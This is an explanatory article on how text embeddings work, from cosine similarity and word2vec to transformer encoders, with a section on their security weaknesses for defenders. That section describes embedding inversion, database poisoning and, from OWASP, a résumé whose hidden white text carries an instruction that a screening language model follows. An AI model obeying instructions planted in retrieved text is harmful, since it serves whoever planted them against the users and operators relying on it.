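# Text embeddings: how meaning becomes positions in space, and the security weaknesses this creates

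## From a text to a stored vector: the steps and who can interfere with them

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that represents a piece of text. The model that computes it is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Search engines use embeddings to find relevant pages that share few or no words with the query. Companies use them to search their own manuals and contracts, and AI assistants use them to look up documents before answering. Embeddings also create two security risks. Someone who obtains the numbers may be able to recover the text, and someone who can add material to the collection being searched may be able to influence the results.

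### Vectors and the angle between them

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and its dimension is how many numbers the list has. The vector (2, 5) has dimension 2, and on graph paper it is an arrow from the origin to the point 2 across and 5 up. An embedding typically has several hundred numbers, sometimes a few thousand. The formulas for length and angle work the same way in a thousand dimensions as in two, even though nobody can picture an arrow there.

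The basic operation is the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results.

a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

The length of a vector, written ‖a‖, is the square root of its dot product with itself. Dividing the dot product of two vectors by both their lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which people in this field call cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

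The cosine is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Many systems scale every vector to length 1, making it a unit vector, before storing it. The dot product of two unit vectors equals their cosine, because dividing by their lengths changes nothing.

In this example, a clinic lets patients and staff search a collection of three short texts. A patient types "side effects of metformin" (metformin is a common diabetes drug). The vectors below are made up. Each has length 1 and only three dimensions, so readers can check the arithmetic by hand.

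| Text | Vector | Dot product with the query | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query: "side effects of metformin" | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | – | – |
| "Metformin may cause nausea" | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 | 0.96 |
| "Appointments for diabetes patients" | (0.48, 0.8, 0.36) | 0.384 + 0.48 + 0 | 0.864 |
| "Clinic opening hours" | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 + 0.36 + 0 | 0.36 |

The nausea document comes first, at an angle of about 16 degrees from the query. The appointments page follows at about 30 degrees and the opening hours at about 69. A search for matching words would also have found the nausea document, through the word "metformin", but it would have given the other two the same score of zero. The embedding search separates them, because a page about diabetes patients is nearer in subject to a diabetes drug than a timetable is. (It still doesn't answer the patient's question. A high cosine means that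 two texts sit close together for this encoder, and no more than that.)

In real embeddings, meaning lies in the positions of vectors relative to one another. A single coordinate usually has no meaning that a person could put into words, so coordinates can rarely be given labels such as "drugs", "patients" or "administration".

### From the text to the answer

Before the clinic can search its documents, its software has to turn them into vectors. It first splits long documents into passages, because a single vector for a forty-page manual would represent any one page poorly. A tokenizer, a small program that comes with the model, then cuts each passage into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It might keep "nausea" whole but split "metformin" into "met", "form" and "in". Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, which often has tens of thousands of entries.

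The encoder is a model that takes this sequence of token numbers and outputs one vector. The vector has the same dimension whether the text is four words long or four hundred. Some clinics would run the encoder on their own machines, but many would rent it from a provider over the internet. A clinic that rents it sends the provider the plain text of every document and later of every query, which raises a confidentiality question before any vector exists.

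A vector database then stores each vector with an identifier, some labels (department, date, who may see it) and usually either the passage itself or a pointer to it. A thief who copies a database containing both vectors and passages can read the passages directly. How much someone can learn from the vectors alone matters when they are stored or sent without their texts, for instance in a cache, a log, or the systems of an outside company that runs only the search.

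The software can compare a query with every document when there are only three, but this gets slow with ten million. The database therefore builds an index, a data structure that groups or links nearby vectors in advance so that a search can skip most of the collection. The usual drawback is that the search occasionally misses a vector it should have found.

When the patient's query arrives, the same encoder turns it into a vector, because a different encoder would generally place the same text at an unrelated position. The database then returns the k nearest stored vectors, where k is a number the clinic has chosen. Unless somebody has also set a minimum score, it returns k vectors however far away they are. At k = 3, the results for a question about drug side effects include the clinic's opening hours.

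Retrieval ranks documents by relevance, without considering whether the user is authorized to see them. Arceo and Narsing's *Securing the Agent*, a paper from the software company Red Hat, calls this a fundamental problem of existing designs in which several customers or departments share one system. Suppose the clinic adds an internal note about a nurse who gave a patient too much metformin. For the query above, that note might well outrank the leaflet on nausea. Only a separate filter, which somebody has to build and keep up to date, would stop the patient from seeing it.

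In the last step, the software delivers the retrieved passages. In ordinary search, a person sees a list of titles and picks from it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software puts the passages and the patient's question into a single prompt, and a language model writes an answer from them. The model usually receives only the text of the passages, not the vectors used to select them. RAG lets a clinic get answers from its own current documents without retraining a model. But the reader sees one fluent paragraph instead of a list of titles, and may not know which passages it is based on. And because the prompt is all text, a command inside a passage arrives in the same form as the clinic's own instructions to the model.

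### What an attacker can reach

Each of these steps is open to interference, but by different people. The table sorts the kinds of access by whether they threaten the secrecy of the stored texts or the correctness of search results.

| Access | How someone gets it | What it allows | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading stored vectors | A leaked database password, a misconfigured server, a log in the wrong hands | Comparing the vectors with one another and with guesses; trying to reconstruct the texts | Secrecy |
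| Querying the encoder | An account with the provider, or a download if the model is public | Computing the vector of any text the attacker likes | Neither by itself; it strengthens the other attacks |
| Adding a document | A web form, a shared folder, a mailbox or web page from which the system collects text | Placing text that searches then return | Correctness |
| Writing a vector directly | Write permission on the database, perhaps through a stolen application key | Placing a vector at any position, with any text attached; replacing or deleting others | Correctness |
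| Reading the disk | A stolen drive, a copied backup, an administrator's account at the hosting company | Copying the vectors, the index, usually the texts, and perhaps deleted entries that the database has not yet erased | Secrecy |

An attacker can read stored vectors through the database or directly off the disk, and each route needs a different defence. Disk encryption protects the vectors from someone who steals the drive, but not from someone with a working password, because the database decrypts the data for them as it would for any other user.

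An attacker who can write vectors directly has more control than one who can only submit documents. Someone with write access can store (0.8, 0.6, 0), the exact position of the metformin query, and attach any text to it. That entry scores 1 and ranks above the genuine leaflet, which scores 0.96. An attacker who can only submit documents has to find wording that the encoder will place near the query, which is harder, though many more people can try it.

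Many encoders can be downloaded by anyone, so a cautious designer assumes that every attacker already has the access described in the encoder row. This access alone reveals nothing about the clinic. But an attacker who has also stolen vectors can use the encoder to check guesses about the original texts, and one who can add a document can test it on their own copy of the encoder before submitting it to the clinic's system.

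The table omits permission to search because the service exists to grant it. If the permission filter is missing or faulty, a patient making an ordinary query also threatens secrecy.

### Why stored vectors looked harmless

For a long time, engineers commonly treated embeddings as safe to store and share, even when they would never have treated the original texts that way. This seemed reasonable because a row of several hundred decimals looks like noise. Encoders also come without a matching decoder to turn the numbers back into words, and they compress texts of any length into a list of fixed length, which must lose some information.

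The argument from loss is the most plausible of these, and it holds for long texts, but it is weak for short ones. A passage of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 needs at most about 480 bits to write down (32 times just under 15). A vector of 768 numbers at 32 bits each takes up 24,576 bits, about 50 times as much. Much of that space may hold nothing useful, so the vector may still not contain the whole text. But we can't conclude from its fixed length alone that a short passage has been lost.

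People also compared embeddings, more or less explicitly, with cryptographic hashes. A website that hashes a password stores a short string from which, if the password is a good one, nobody can feasibly compute the original. The security firm SecureLayer7 warns that embeddings are "not a safe one-way hash". Changing one letter of a password changes the whole hash, so an attacker who guesses wrong learns only that the guess was wrong. An encoder is designed to give similar texts similar vectors, so an attacker can estimate how close a wrong guess is by comparing its vector with the stored one.

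Suppose a thief has the clinic's stored vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), does not know its text, and can query the encoder. "Clinic opening hours" gives a cosine of 0.48 with the stolen vector, "appointments for diabetes patients" gives 0.928, and "side effects of metformin" gives 0.96. None of these guesses is the original text, but the thief can tell from the scores that it concerns a diabetes drug and probably what the drug does to people. Researchers have gone further and built models that generate the text from the vector.

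### How OWASP lists the problem

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation for software security, publishes a ranked list of the ten main risks in applications that use large language models. The 2025 edition added an entry for embeddings, in eighth place. In *OWASP's Updated Top 10 LLM Includes Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, Walsh described the update as widening the list's scope from models to all the software around them.

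The entry itself, OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, concerns systems that use RAG and covers five risks:

- unauthorized access to embeddings and to the sensitive data in them;
- leaks between users or customers who share a vector database, together with conflicts between sources that contradict each other;
- embedding inversion, meaning the reconstruction of texts from their vectors;
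- poisoning of the data, deliberate or accidental;
- unwanted changes in the language model's behaviour once it answers from retrieved text.

Inversion is specific to embeddings, but weak access control can affect any database. OWASP's example of changed behaviour is a model that still gives a worried student correct advice on loans, but with less sympathy than before. That is a quality problem and involves no attacker. In the poisoning scenario, an applicant hides an instruction in a résumé as white text on a white background, and the language model that screens candidates follows it. The vectors play little part in this attack, because a recruiter who asks about the candidate will retrieve the résumé with or without the hidden text. The harm occurs when the model processes that text as an instruction.

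OWASP recommends four measures against these risks: permission-aware databases with strict partitions between groups, validation of documents and their sources, review and labelling of data from different origins before anyone combines them, and retrieval logs that nobody can alter. These are sensible, and the first is the filter that the clinic needed for its note about the nurse. But none of the four changes the vectors, so they make theft less likely but don't protect a stolen copy.

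OWASP (2026) published a new edition on August 3, 2026. The entry is ninth in that edition, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with the OWASP project. Both the old and new numbers are in use. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a developer's guide to the list, noted that OWASP's landing page still showed the 2025 order on August 12.

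The entry's drop of one place means little, since misinformation and unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources) moved above it while improper output handling fell below it to tenth. The rank also does not measure how often such attacks happen. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reported that practitioners' votes made up 75 per cent of the score and data on 6,639 real incidents made up the rest. The incident data came from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and the unnoticed copying of a vector store may never be recorded in either.

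Accounts of the new edition differ on whether the entry has grown. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security vendor's summary, describes its scope as unchanged. SC Media describes it as covering the technology beneath RAG, semantic search and AI memory (the notes an assistant keeps between conversations), whereas the 2025 text mentions only RAG. SC Media also reports a stronger warning that, in shared systems, an attacker may be able to infer things about other customers' documents even with authentication in place. Authentication verifies who is asking but does not determine which stored vectors the database compares with the question.

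## Learning vectors for words from the words around them

In 1954 the linguist Zellig Harris proposed that words which occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. Linguists call this the distributional hypothesis. It lets a computer place words by meaning, and it is older than the neural networks that now use it. Someone who doesn't know the word "metformin" but keeps seeing it near "glucose", "tablet" and "dose" will guess that it is a drug and perhaps even what it treats. The idea appeals to engineers because they can apply it with only a lot of text, without a dictionary or human labels.

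The first popular methods for learning vectors from surrounding words gave each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appeared in. Encoders for whole passages came later, and they still begin by looking up a vector for each token. Researchers also understand the single-word case best, so it is a good place to see how a position comes to reflect a meaning.

### Counting neighbours

The simplest method is to count which words appear near each other. A program goes through the text and pairs each word with its context words, which are the words within a short distance, say two to either side. Suppose a few of the clinic's documents yield 100 such pairs. The table gives invented counts for these pairs, and the next paragraph explains the numbers in brackets.

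| Word | near "glucose" | near "dose" | near "payment" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| metformin | 12 (0.69) | 7 (0.56) | 1 (−2.30) | 20 |
| insulin | 18 (0.69) | 10 (0.51) | 2 (−2.01) | 30 |
| invoice | 0 (−∞) | 3 (−1.20) | 47 (0.63) | 50 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 | 100 |

Raw counts mostly reflect how common the words are. "Insulin" turns up near "glucose" more often than "metformin" does, but only because it turns up more often altogether. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), the number in brackets, corrects for this. It compares the count with what we would expect if words fell together at random:

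PMI(w, c) = log [ #(w, c) · |D| / (#(w) · #(c)) ]

Here #(w, c) is the count for the pair, #(w) and #(c) are the row and column totals, and |D| is the total number of pairs. For metformin and glucose, the PMI is the natural logarithm of (12 × 100) / (20 × 30), which is log 2, or 0.69. A PMI of zero means that the two words appear together as often as they would by chance.

The rows for the two drugs now look almost identical, and each row is already a crude embedding. If we set the negative values to zero, a common simplification, the cosine between "metformin" and "insulin" is above 0.99, while the cosine between either drug and "invoice" is 0. But each row needs a number for every context word in the language, which can mean a hundred thousand numbers or more. Before we set negative values to zero, the cell for "invoice" and "glucose" is also unusable as a coordinate, because the two words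 never appeared together and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

### Word2vec: training instead of counting

Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, trained short vectors directly, without building the table. Their method, part of the word2vec software package, starts from the skip-gram model, which is trained to predict a word's neighbours from the word itself. Each word has two vectors, v for when it is the centre word and u for when it is context. Engineers usually keep v as the embedding and discard u.

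A full prediction would assign a probability to every word in the vocabulary at every step, and Mikolov and colleagues put typical vocabularies at between a hundred thousand and ten million words. They replaced the prediction with an easier task called negative sampling. The program takes one real pair from the text, then makes k fake pairs by putting randomly drawn words in place of the context word. It adjusts the vectors so that real pairs score high and fake ones low. For a centre word w, a real context c and drawn words n, the loss (the number that training tries to make small) is

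L = −log σ(u_c · v_w) − Σₙ log σ(−u_n · v_w)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first term is small when the model gives the real pair a high probability of being real. Each term of the sum is small when it gives a fake pair a low one. (Mikolov and colleagues wrote the second part as an average over all possible draws. The sum over drawn words, which is what a program computes, appears in *Exploring phrase-compositionality in skip-gram models* (2016).)

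Calculus then gives the direction in which to move each vector. With a step size η, one update is:

- v_w gains η(1 − σ(u_c · v_w)) u_c and loses η σ(u_n · v_w) u_n for every drawn word;
- u_c gains η(1 − σ(u_c · v_w)) v_w;
- each u_n loses η σ(u_n · v_w) v_w.

All three use the old values. In this example, "metformin" is the centre word, "nausea" is the real context and "invoice" is the single fake one. The vectors have two dimensions, and η = 0.5, which is far larger than the values used in practice.

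| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| v for "metformin" | (1, 0) | (0.63, 0.25) |
| u for "nausea" | (0, 1) | (0.25, 1) |
| u for "invoice" | (1, 0) | (0.63, 0) |
| Probability that metformin–nausea is real | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Probability that metformin–invoice is real | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Loss | 2.01 | 1.42 |

The size of each step grows with the error, so a real pair that already scores 0.99 barely changes the vectors. After billions of pairs, "metformin" and "insulin" end up close together even if no sentence contains both, because their vectors have been moved toward the same context vectors.

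Mikolov and colleagues chose several of the settings by trial and error. They found 5 to 20 fake pairs per real pair useful for small collections of text, and as few as 2 to 5 for large ones. They drew the fake words in proportion to frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 10,000 times as common as another comes up only 1,000 times as often. This worked better on every task they tried than drawing words in proportion to frequency itself or giving every word an equal chance. They also skipped most occurrences of very common words such as "the", which appears near almost everything and so gives little information about its neighbours. Under their formula, a word that makes up one per cent of the text loses about 97 per cent of its occurrences. On a billion words of news, with five fake pairs per real pair, skipping cut the training time from 38 minutes to 14 without loss of accuracy.

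### The table behind the vectors

A year later it turned out that training and counting were much closer than they looked. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), asked what value the dot product x = u_c · v_w would take if training could set it freely for each pair. Over the whole text, the pair occurs #(w, c) times as a real one and, on average, k · #(w) · #(c) / |D| times as a fake one. (They assume that the program draws fake words by plain frequency.) The loss from this pair is lowest where the two pressures balance:

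#(w, c) · σ(−x) = k · [#(w) · #(c) / |D|] · σ(x)

Since σ(x) / σ(−x) equals eˣ, we can solve for x:

x = log [ #(w, c) · |D| / (#(w) · #(c)) ] − log k = PMI(w, c) − log k

In the clinic's table, metformin and glucose occur together 12 times. With k = 5, the program also makes about 5 × 20 × 30 / 100 = 30 fake pairs of the same two words. Its best estimate of the probability that the pair is real is therefore 12/42, which corresponds to x = −0.92, or 0.69 minus log 5.

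So the dot products between all the v vectors and all the u vectors approximate the PMI table, shifted by a constant. This is matrix factorisation, which means writing one big table as a product of two thin ones. Levy and Goldberg worked with the English Wikipedia and a vocabulary of 189,533 words. The full table for that vocabulary has about 36 billion cells, while two sets of 500-dimensional vectors hold about 190 million numbers.

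Word2vec's factorisation is only approximate because, in practice, the vectors never have enough dimensions to match every cell in the table. Its loss penalises errors on frequent pairs more than errors on rare ones. When Levy and Goldberg factorised a version of the table with a standard algebraic method instead, their vectors matched word2vec's at judging which words are similar. But on grammatical analogies (good is to best as smart is to smartest), their best vectors got 45 per cent right, compared with 63 per cent for word2vec's best.

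Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found a much wider gap when they took the 2014 result literally. They trained on two billion tokens of Wikipedia. Word2vec answered 68.0 per cent of a standard set of analogy questions, and vectors from the plain PMI table 8.4 per cent. They blame pairs that rarely or never meet, such as "invoice" and "glucose", whose enormous negative values use up most of the vectors' capacity. Approximating word2vec's loss near its starting point gave them a tamer target:

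M(w, c) = [P(w, c) − P(w)P(c)] / ½[P(w, c) + P(w)P(c)]

For metformin and glucose, M is 0.67, close to the PMI of 0.69. But M never falls below −2, which is its value for invoice and glucose. Vectors from this table scored 66.3 per cent, nearly as well as word2vec. The simplified model learns the table's main directions one at a time, starting with the strongest. On Wikipedia, the first three corresponded to biography, government and geography. The proof assumes that u and v are the same vector, which they are not in ordinary word2vec. The match in the experiments is close enough that I would not worry much about it.

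### King, man, woman and queen

Subtracting one word vector from another gives an arrow between the two words. In many sets of word vectors, the arrow from "man" to "king" roughly matches the arrow from "woman" to "queen", so that

v_king − v_man + v_woman ≈ v_queen

Nobody trains the vectors to do this. Levy and Goldberg's result suggests where it comes from, because the PMI of a word and a context is also log [P(c | w) / P(c)], and subtraction cancels everything the two words share:

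(v_king − v_man) · u_c ≈ log [ P(c | king) / P(c | man) ]

The arrow from "man" to "king" therefore represents how much more likely each context word is to appear near "king" than near "man". "Throne" is much more likely to appear near "king", while "breakfast" is perhaps about equally likely to appear near either. If the ratios are the same for "queen" and "woman", the arrows from "man" to "king" and from "woman" to "queen" are the same.

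Mikolov and colleagues used questions of this kind as their main test (Germany is to Berlin as France is to what?) and got up to 61 per cent right. They mention in parentheses that they removed the question's own words from the candidate answers, which makes a large difference. For example, if "man" is at (1, 1), "woman" at (1, 2), "king" at (5, 1) and "queen" at (5, 4), then "king" − "man" + "woman" is (5, 2). Its cosine is 0.98 with "king" and 0.96 with "queen", so the answer is "queen" only if "king" is excluded.

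This happens with real vectors too. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) reports that without the exclusion, the method tends to return one of the question's words, usually the one in the position of "king", because the arrows are not similar enough for the arithmetic to work. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, had pointed out that even with the exclusion, a correct answer may prove little. "Scream" and "screaming" are so close together that adding the arrow between them to a third word hardly moves it, so the program may just return that word's nearest neighbour. He proposed comparing the method with baselines that leave out the arrow, and running the questions backwards, which should make no difference if the arrows are consistent.

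Analogy scores can also stay high while the error grows. Karkada and colleagues found that as dimensions increase, words spread out and fewer competing words lie nearby, so "Tokyo" can remain the nearest word to Japan + (Paris − France) even as the sum lands further from it. The arithmetic is best read as evidence that word pairs with the same relationship differ in similar directions, which is a weaker claim than the famous equation implies.

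Psychologists also doubt the parallelogram theory because people's own analogies fit it poorly. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and Zhu (2026) compared human answers with those of language models on the same problems. Judges preferred the models' answers, which also fitted the parallelogram better. This suggests that the poor fit may be due partly to how people come up with analogies, rather than to the geometry.

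### When the arrows line up

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, worked out conditions under which the equation holds exactly. They describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, written +1 and −1. With the attributes "royal" and "female", king is (+1, −1), man (−1, −1), woman (−1, +1) and queen (+1, +1). Their main assumption is that each attribute affects the surrounding words independently of the others. Probabilities then multiply across attributes, and since PMI is a logarithm, it becomes a sum with one term per attribute:

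PMI(i, j) = Σₖ log Pₖ(attribute k of word i, attribute k of word j)

An attribute with two values can add only two amounts to a given cell, so switching between them always changes the cell by the same amount. A word's vector is then a fixed starting vector plus or minus one vector for each attribute. For example, king minus man plus woman gives +1 for royal and +1 for female, the values for queen.

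The logarithm is essential to this because in a table of plain ratios the attributes multiply, and the parallelograms break down as the number of dimensions increases. Korchinski and colleagues saw the same contrast on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The logarithmic table did better throughout, and its accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

The model also explains why analogies survive when the pairs that exemplify them are removed from the data. Korchinski and colleagues set every co-occurrence of matched pairs in the Wikipedia table to zero, and accuracy barely dropped. The difference between "king" and "queen" shows up in their relations with thousands of other words, so losing a few cells has little effect. The model is a simplification, as its inventors say, because it doesn't account for words with several meanings, such as "bank", or for attributes that only make sense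 beneath others in a hierarchy.

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observed that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. They proved that word vectors trained on such statistics place the months in a circle, which does not fit a scheme of yes-or-no attributes. If x is a month's place in the year, running from −1 to 1, the two main coordinates are proportional to cos(πx) and sin(πx), and later pairs of coordinates go round two, three or more times with shrinking amplitude. On the main circle, the step from January to February points in the opposite direction to the step from July to August, so no single vector can represent "one month later". Historical years do not repeat, so their vectors form an open curve.

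Karkada and colleagues also removed all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia table, and 1,000-dimensional vectors still placed the months (leaving out the ambiguous "May") around a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" are used more in some seasons than in others, so their co-occurrences with the months preserve the order. The proofs cover only word vectors, but the team found similar shapes in text embedding models and large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument from shifts in time to other kinds of symmetry.

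Parallelograms can arise in other ways. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) derives them from the requirement that every feature be recoverable without error from a small set of vectors, though it too attributes the approximate parallelograms in trained embeddings to co-occurrence. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports additive analogies in sentence embeddings and in the internal states of language models, so the pattern is not unique to word2vec.

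### Social associations in the vectors

Word vectors trained on co-occurrence pick up prejudice as readily as grammar. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) illustrated this with analogies, and its questionnaire asked people to separate appropriate analogies (king is to man as queen is to woman) from stereotypes (doctor is to man as nurse is to woman).

The exclusion rule makes this kind of evidence unreliable. If the question is "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", a program that excludes the question's words can never answer "doctor", even when it is the nearest word. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, accept that word vectors contain human biases, but argue that analogies have exaggerated some biases, may have suggested some that do not exist, and may have hidden others.

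Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published a measure in 2017 that involves no search for an answer. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) adapts a test in which psychologists infer people's associations from reaction times. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y (say, men's and women's names), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (say, career and family words). For each name w, the test computes how much closer it lies to A than to B:

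s(w) = mean cosine of w with the words in A − mean cosine of w with the words in B

The effect size is the difference between the two groups of names, divided by the standard deviation of s over all the names:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y

Suppose two men's names have s values of 0.10 and 0.06, and two women's names have −0.04 and −0.08. The group means differ by 0.14 and the standard deviation is 0.073, so d is 1.92, close to the maximum of 2. Yet the differences in cosine are small, and four names are too few to prove anything. A permutation test compares the observed grouping with all six ways to split the names into two pairs, so even the most extreme split has a one-in-six chance of arising at random.

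Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to word2vec vectors and to GloVe, a similar method that fits vectors to co-occurrence counts. According to *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2020), career words were closer to male names and family words were closer to female names. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) adds that words such as "brother" and "father" were closer to science words than their female counterparts were. Caliskan and colleagues also found that European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reached the same result with larger word lists, but found no clear difference in pleasantness between men's and women's names.

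The size of these effects is less certain than their existence. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, and *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) warns that an effect may be an artefact of how the vectors are distributed. The test also detects only the biases its user thinks to test for. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an American expert who never tests for caste. Its method generates the tests automatically. On three public sets of vectors, it found racial, gender, religious and age biases that crowdworkers largely recognised as common stereotypes.

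Such associations could affect search rankings. When a recruiter searches for "engineer", some résumés could rank lower because of the names on them. Deleting openly sexist sentences from the training text would probably not help much if stereotypes are spread as widely through the vocabulary as the difference between "king" and "queen".

### Tokens that training rarely reaches

A word's vector starts out as random numbers and gets a meaningful position only through training. Word2vec updates v only when its word is the centre word. With a window of five words on each side, a word that occurs five times gets at most 50 real pairs in one pass through the text, while a common word gets millions. Counting is also unreliable for rare words. If a word occurs in one pair out of a million, and its context word occurs in 100, their PMI is log 10,000, or 9.2. That is far above the 0.69 for metformin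 and glucose, even though the two words occurred together only once.

The usual remedy is to drop rare words. Mikolov and colleagues discarded those with fewer than five occurrences, and Levy and Goldberg those with fewer than 100. Developers of large language models cannot do this so easily, because they fix the list of tokens before training the model, sometimes using different text. A string that was common in the text used to choose the tokens may be almost absent from the training text, so its token's vector stays close to its random starting value.

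Rumbelow and Watkins drew attention to the consequences in a 2023 blog post named after one such token, "SolidGoldMagikarp", a username from the web. When users asked GPT models of the time to repeat it, the models gave evasive answers or unrelated words. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) introduced automatic ways to detect under-trained tokens. Both works concern language models of their day, so they do not show whether a particular search encoder has the problem now. An auditor can check by embedding pairs of sentences that differ only in a suspect token. If swapping one meaningless string for another moves the sentence's vector a long way, searches involving that token will be unreliable.

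## Turning a whole passage into one vector

Word2vec gives "bank" one vector, whether the sentence is about a loan or a river. That vector lies somewhere between the two meanings, closer to the one more common in the training text. Averaging the word vectors of a sentence gives a crude vector for the whole sentence, but it ignores word order, so "the nurse called the patient" and "the patient called the nurse" get the same vector.

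Modern encoders avoid both problems with a transformer, the type of neural network that large language models also use.

### Vectors that depend on context

A transformer first looks up a fixed vector for each token and then revises all the vectors in a series of layers. The main operation in a layer is attention. To revise one token's vector, the layer computes its dot product with the vector of every token in the text, including itself. It converts the dot products into weights that add up to 1, with larger dot products getting larger weights, and takes the weighted average of the vectors.

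Suppose the coordinates had labels, the first for money and the second for water. "Bank" starts at (1, 1), "loan" at (2, 0) and "river" at (0, 2). In "bank loan", the vector for "bank" has a dot product of 2 with itself and 2 with "loan", so the two get equal weight and the new vector for "bank" is their average, (1.5, 0.5). In "river bank", the new vector for "bank" is (0.5, 1.5). The two vectors for "bank" started out identical, but after one layer their cosine similarity is 0.6.

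Real layers also multiply the vectors by trained matrices before scoring and mixing them, run several attention operations side by side, and use each token's position, so order matters. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Google encoder with 24 layers that represents each token with 512 numbers.

Language models that write text normally use causal attention, which lets a token draw only on the tokens before it. In "bank loan", the vector for "bank" would stay at (1, 1), because "loan" comes later. Google's team started from a text-writing model, Gemma 4, and removed this restriction. In *Qwen3 Embedding*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) kept it for the encoders they built at Alibaba, which affects how those encoders turn many vectors into one.

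### Pooling: from many vectors to one

The encoder's last layer still outputs one vector per token. Pooling reduces these to a single vector, and encoders do it in three main ways.

The simplest method is to average the token vectors. This suits encoders whose tokens can all draw on the whole text. Google uses it in EmbeddingGemma 2 and in the larger encoder that *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes. Unlike an average of word2vec vectors, this average depends on word order, because the token vectors do.

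Another way is to put a special token in front of the text and keep only its final vector. The token has no meaning of its own, so training can make its vector a summary of the rest. BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, made this popular. Without further training, the result is poor, often worse than averaging plain word vectors. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues compared six search encoders in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025), four of which use the special token and two of which average the tokens' final vectors.

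With causal attention, only the last token can draw on the whole passage, so its vector is the natural one to keep. Zhang and colleagues add an end marker to each text and use that marker's vector. The encoders in Microsoft's *harrier-oss-v1* family also use the last token's vector.

EmbeddingGemma 2 then multiplies the pooled vector by one more matrix, which turns 512 numbers into 768, and scales the result to length 1. Multiplying by a matrix can't add information, so the 768 numbers contain no more than the 512 did.

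### Contrastive training

A transformer that predicts words well does not automatically produce good search vectors. Contrastive training gets it there with pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. It resembles word2vec's negative sampling, with passages in place of words. For each query, the program computes the cosine s₊ with the matching text and the cosines with a number of negatives, which are texts that do not match. The loss is

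L = −log [ exp(s₊/t) / Σ exp(s/t) ]

The sum covers the match and all the negatives. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the match, and t, the temperature, controls how sharply differences in similarity affect it. Here is the calculation for one match and two negatives:

| Text | Cosine s | exp(s/t) at t = 0.05 | Probability at t = 0.05 | Probability at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
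| Match | 0.8 | 8,886,111 | 0.982 | 0.41 |
| Negative | 0.6 | 162,755 | 0.018 | 0.34 |
| Negative | 0.3 | 403 | 0.00004 | 0.25 |

At t = 0.05 the match gets a probability of about 0.98 and the loss is 0.018. At t = 1 the same similarities give a loss of 0.89. The temperature also affects how hard training pushes each negative away, because the push is proportional to the negative's probability. Training pushes the nearer negative about 400 times as hard as the farther one at t = 0.05, but only 1.35 times as hard at t = 1.

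Most negatives don't have to be searched for. If the program handles 1,000 pairs at a time (a batch), each query can use the other 999 queries' matching texts as negatives. But nearly all of those texts are about something else, so an encoder can reject them by subject alone. Developers therefore add hard negatives, which look relevant but don't answer the query, such as a page on metformin doses for the query "side effects of metformin". If that page replaces the nearer negative in the table and scores 0.78, the probability of the match falls to 0.60 and the loss rises to 0.51.

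Some negatives are actually good answers that nobody has labelled, and a low temperature makes training push them away from the query especially hard. Zhang and colleagues leave out any negative whose similarity to the query exceeds the match's by more than 0.1. Google's two teams remove only duplicates. Zhang and colleagues and the EmbeddingGemma team also use other queries as negatives for a query, and other documents as negatives for a document. According to Schechter Vera and colleagues, this keeps queries and documents from clustering in separate regions of the space.

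The choice of training pairs strongly affects how well an encoder finds relevant passages. Contriever, one of the encoders that Fayyaz and colleagues tested, learned from pairs of segments taken from the same document. Such segments share a subject, but one doesn't usually answer a question posed by the other. On a standard set of questions, with 2.7 million passages to search, Contriever's top ten results included 41 per cent of the relevant passages. A version trained further on real search queries and labelled passages found 71 per cent.

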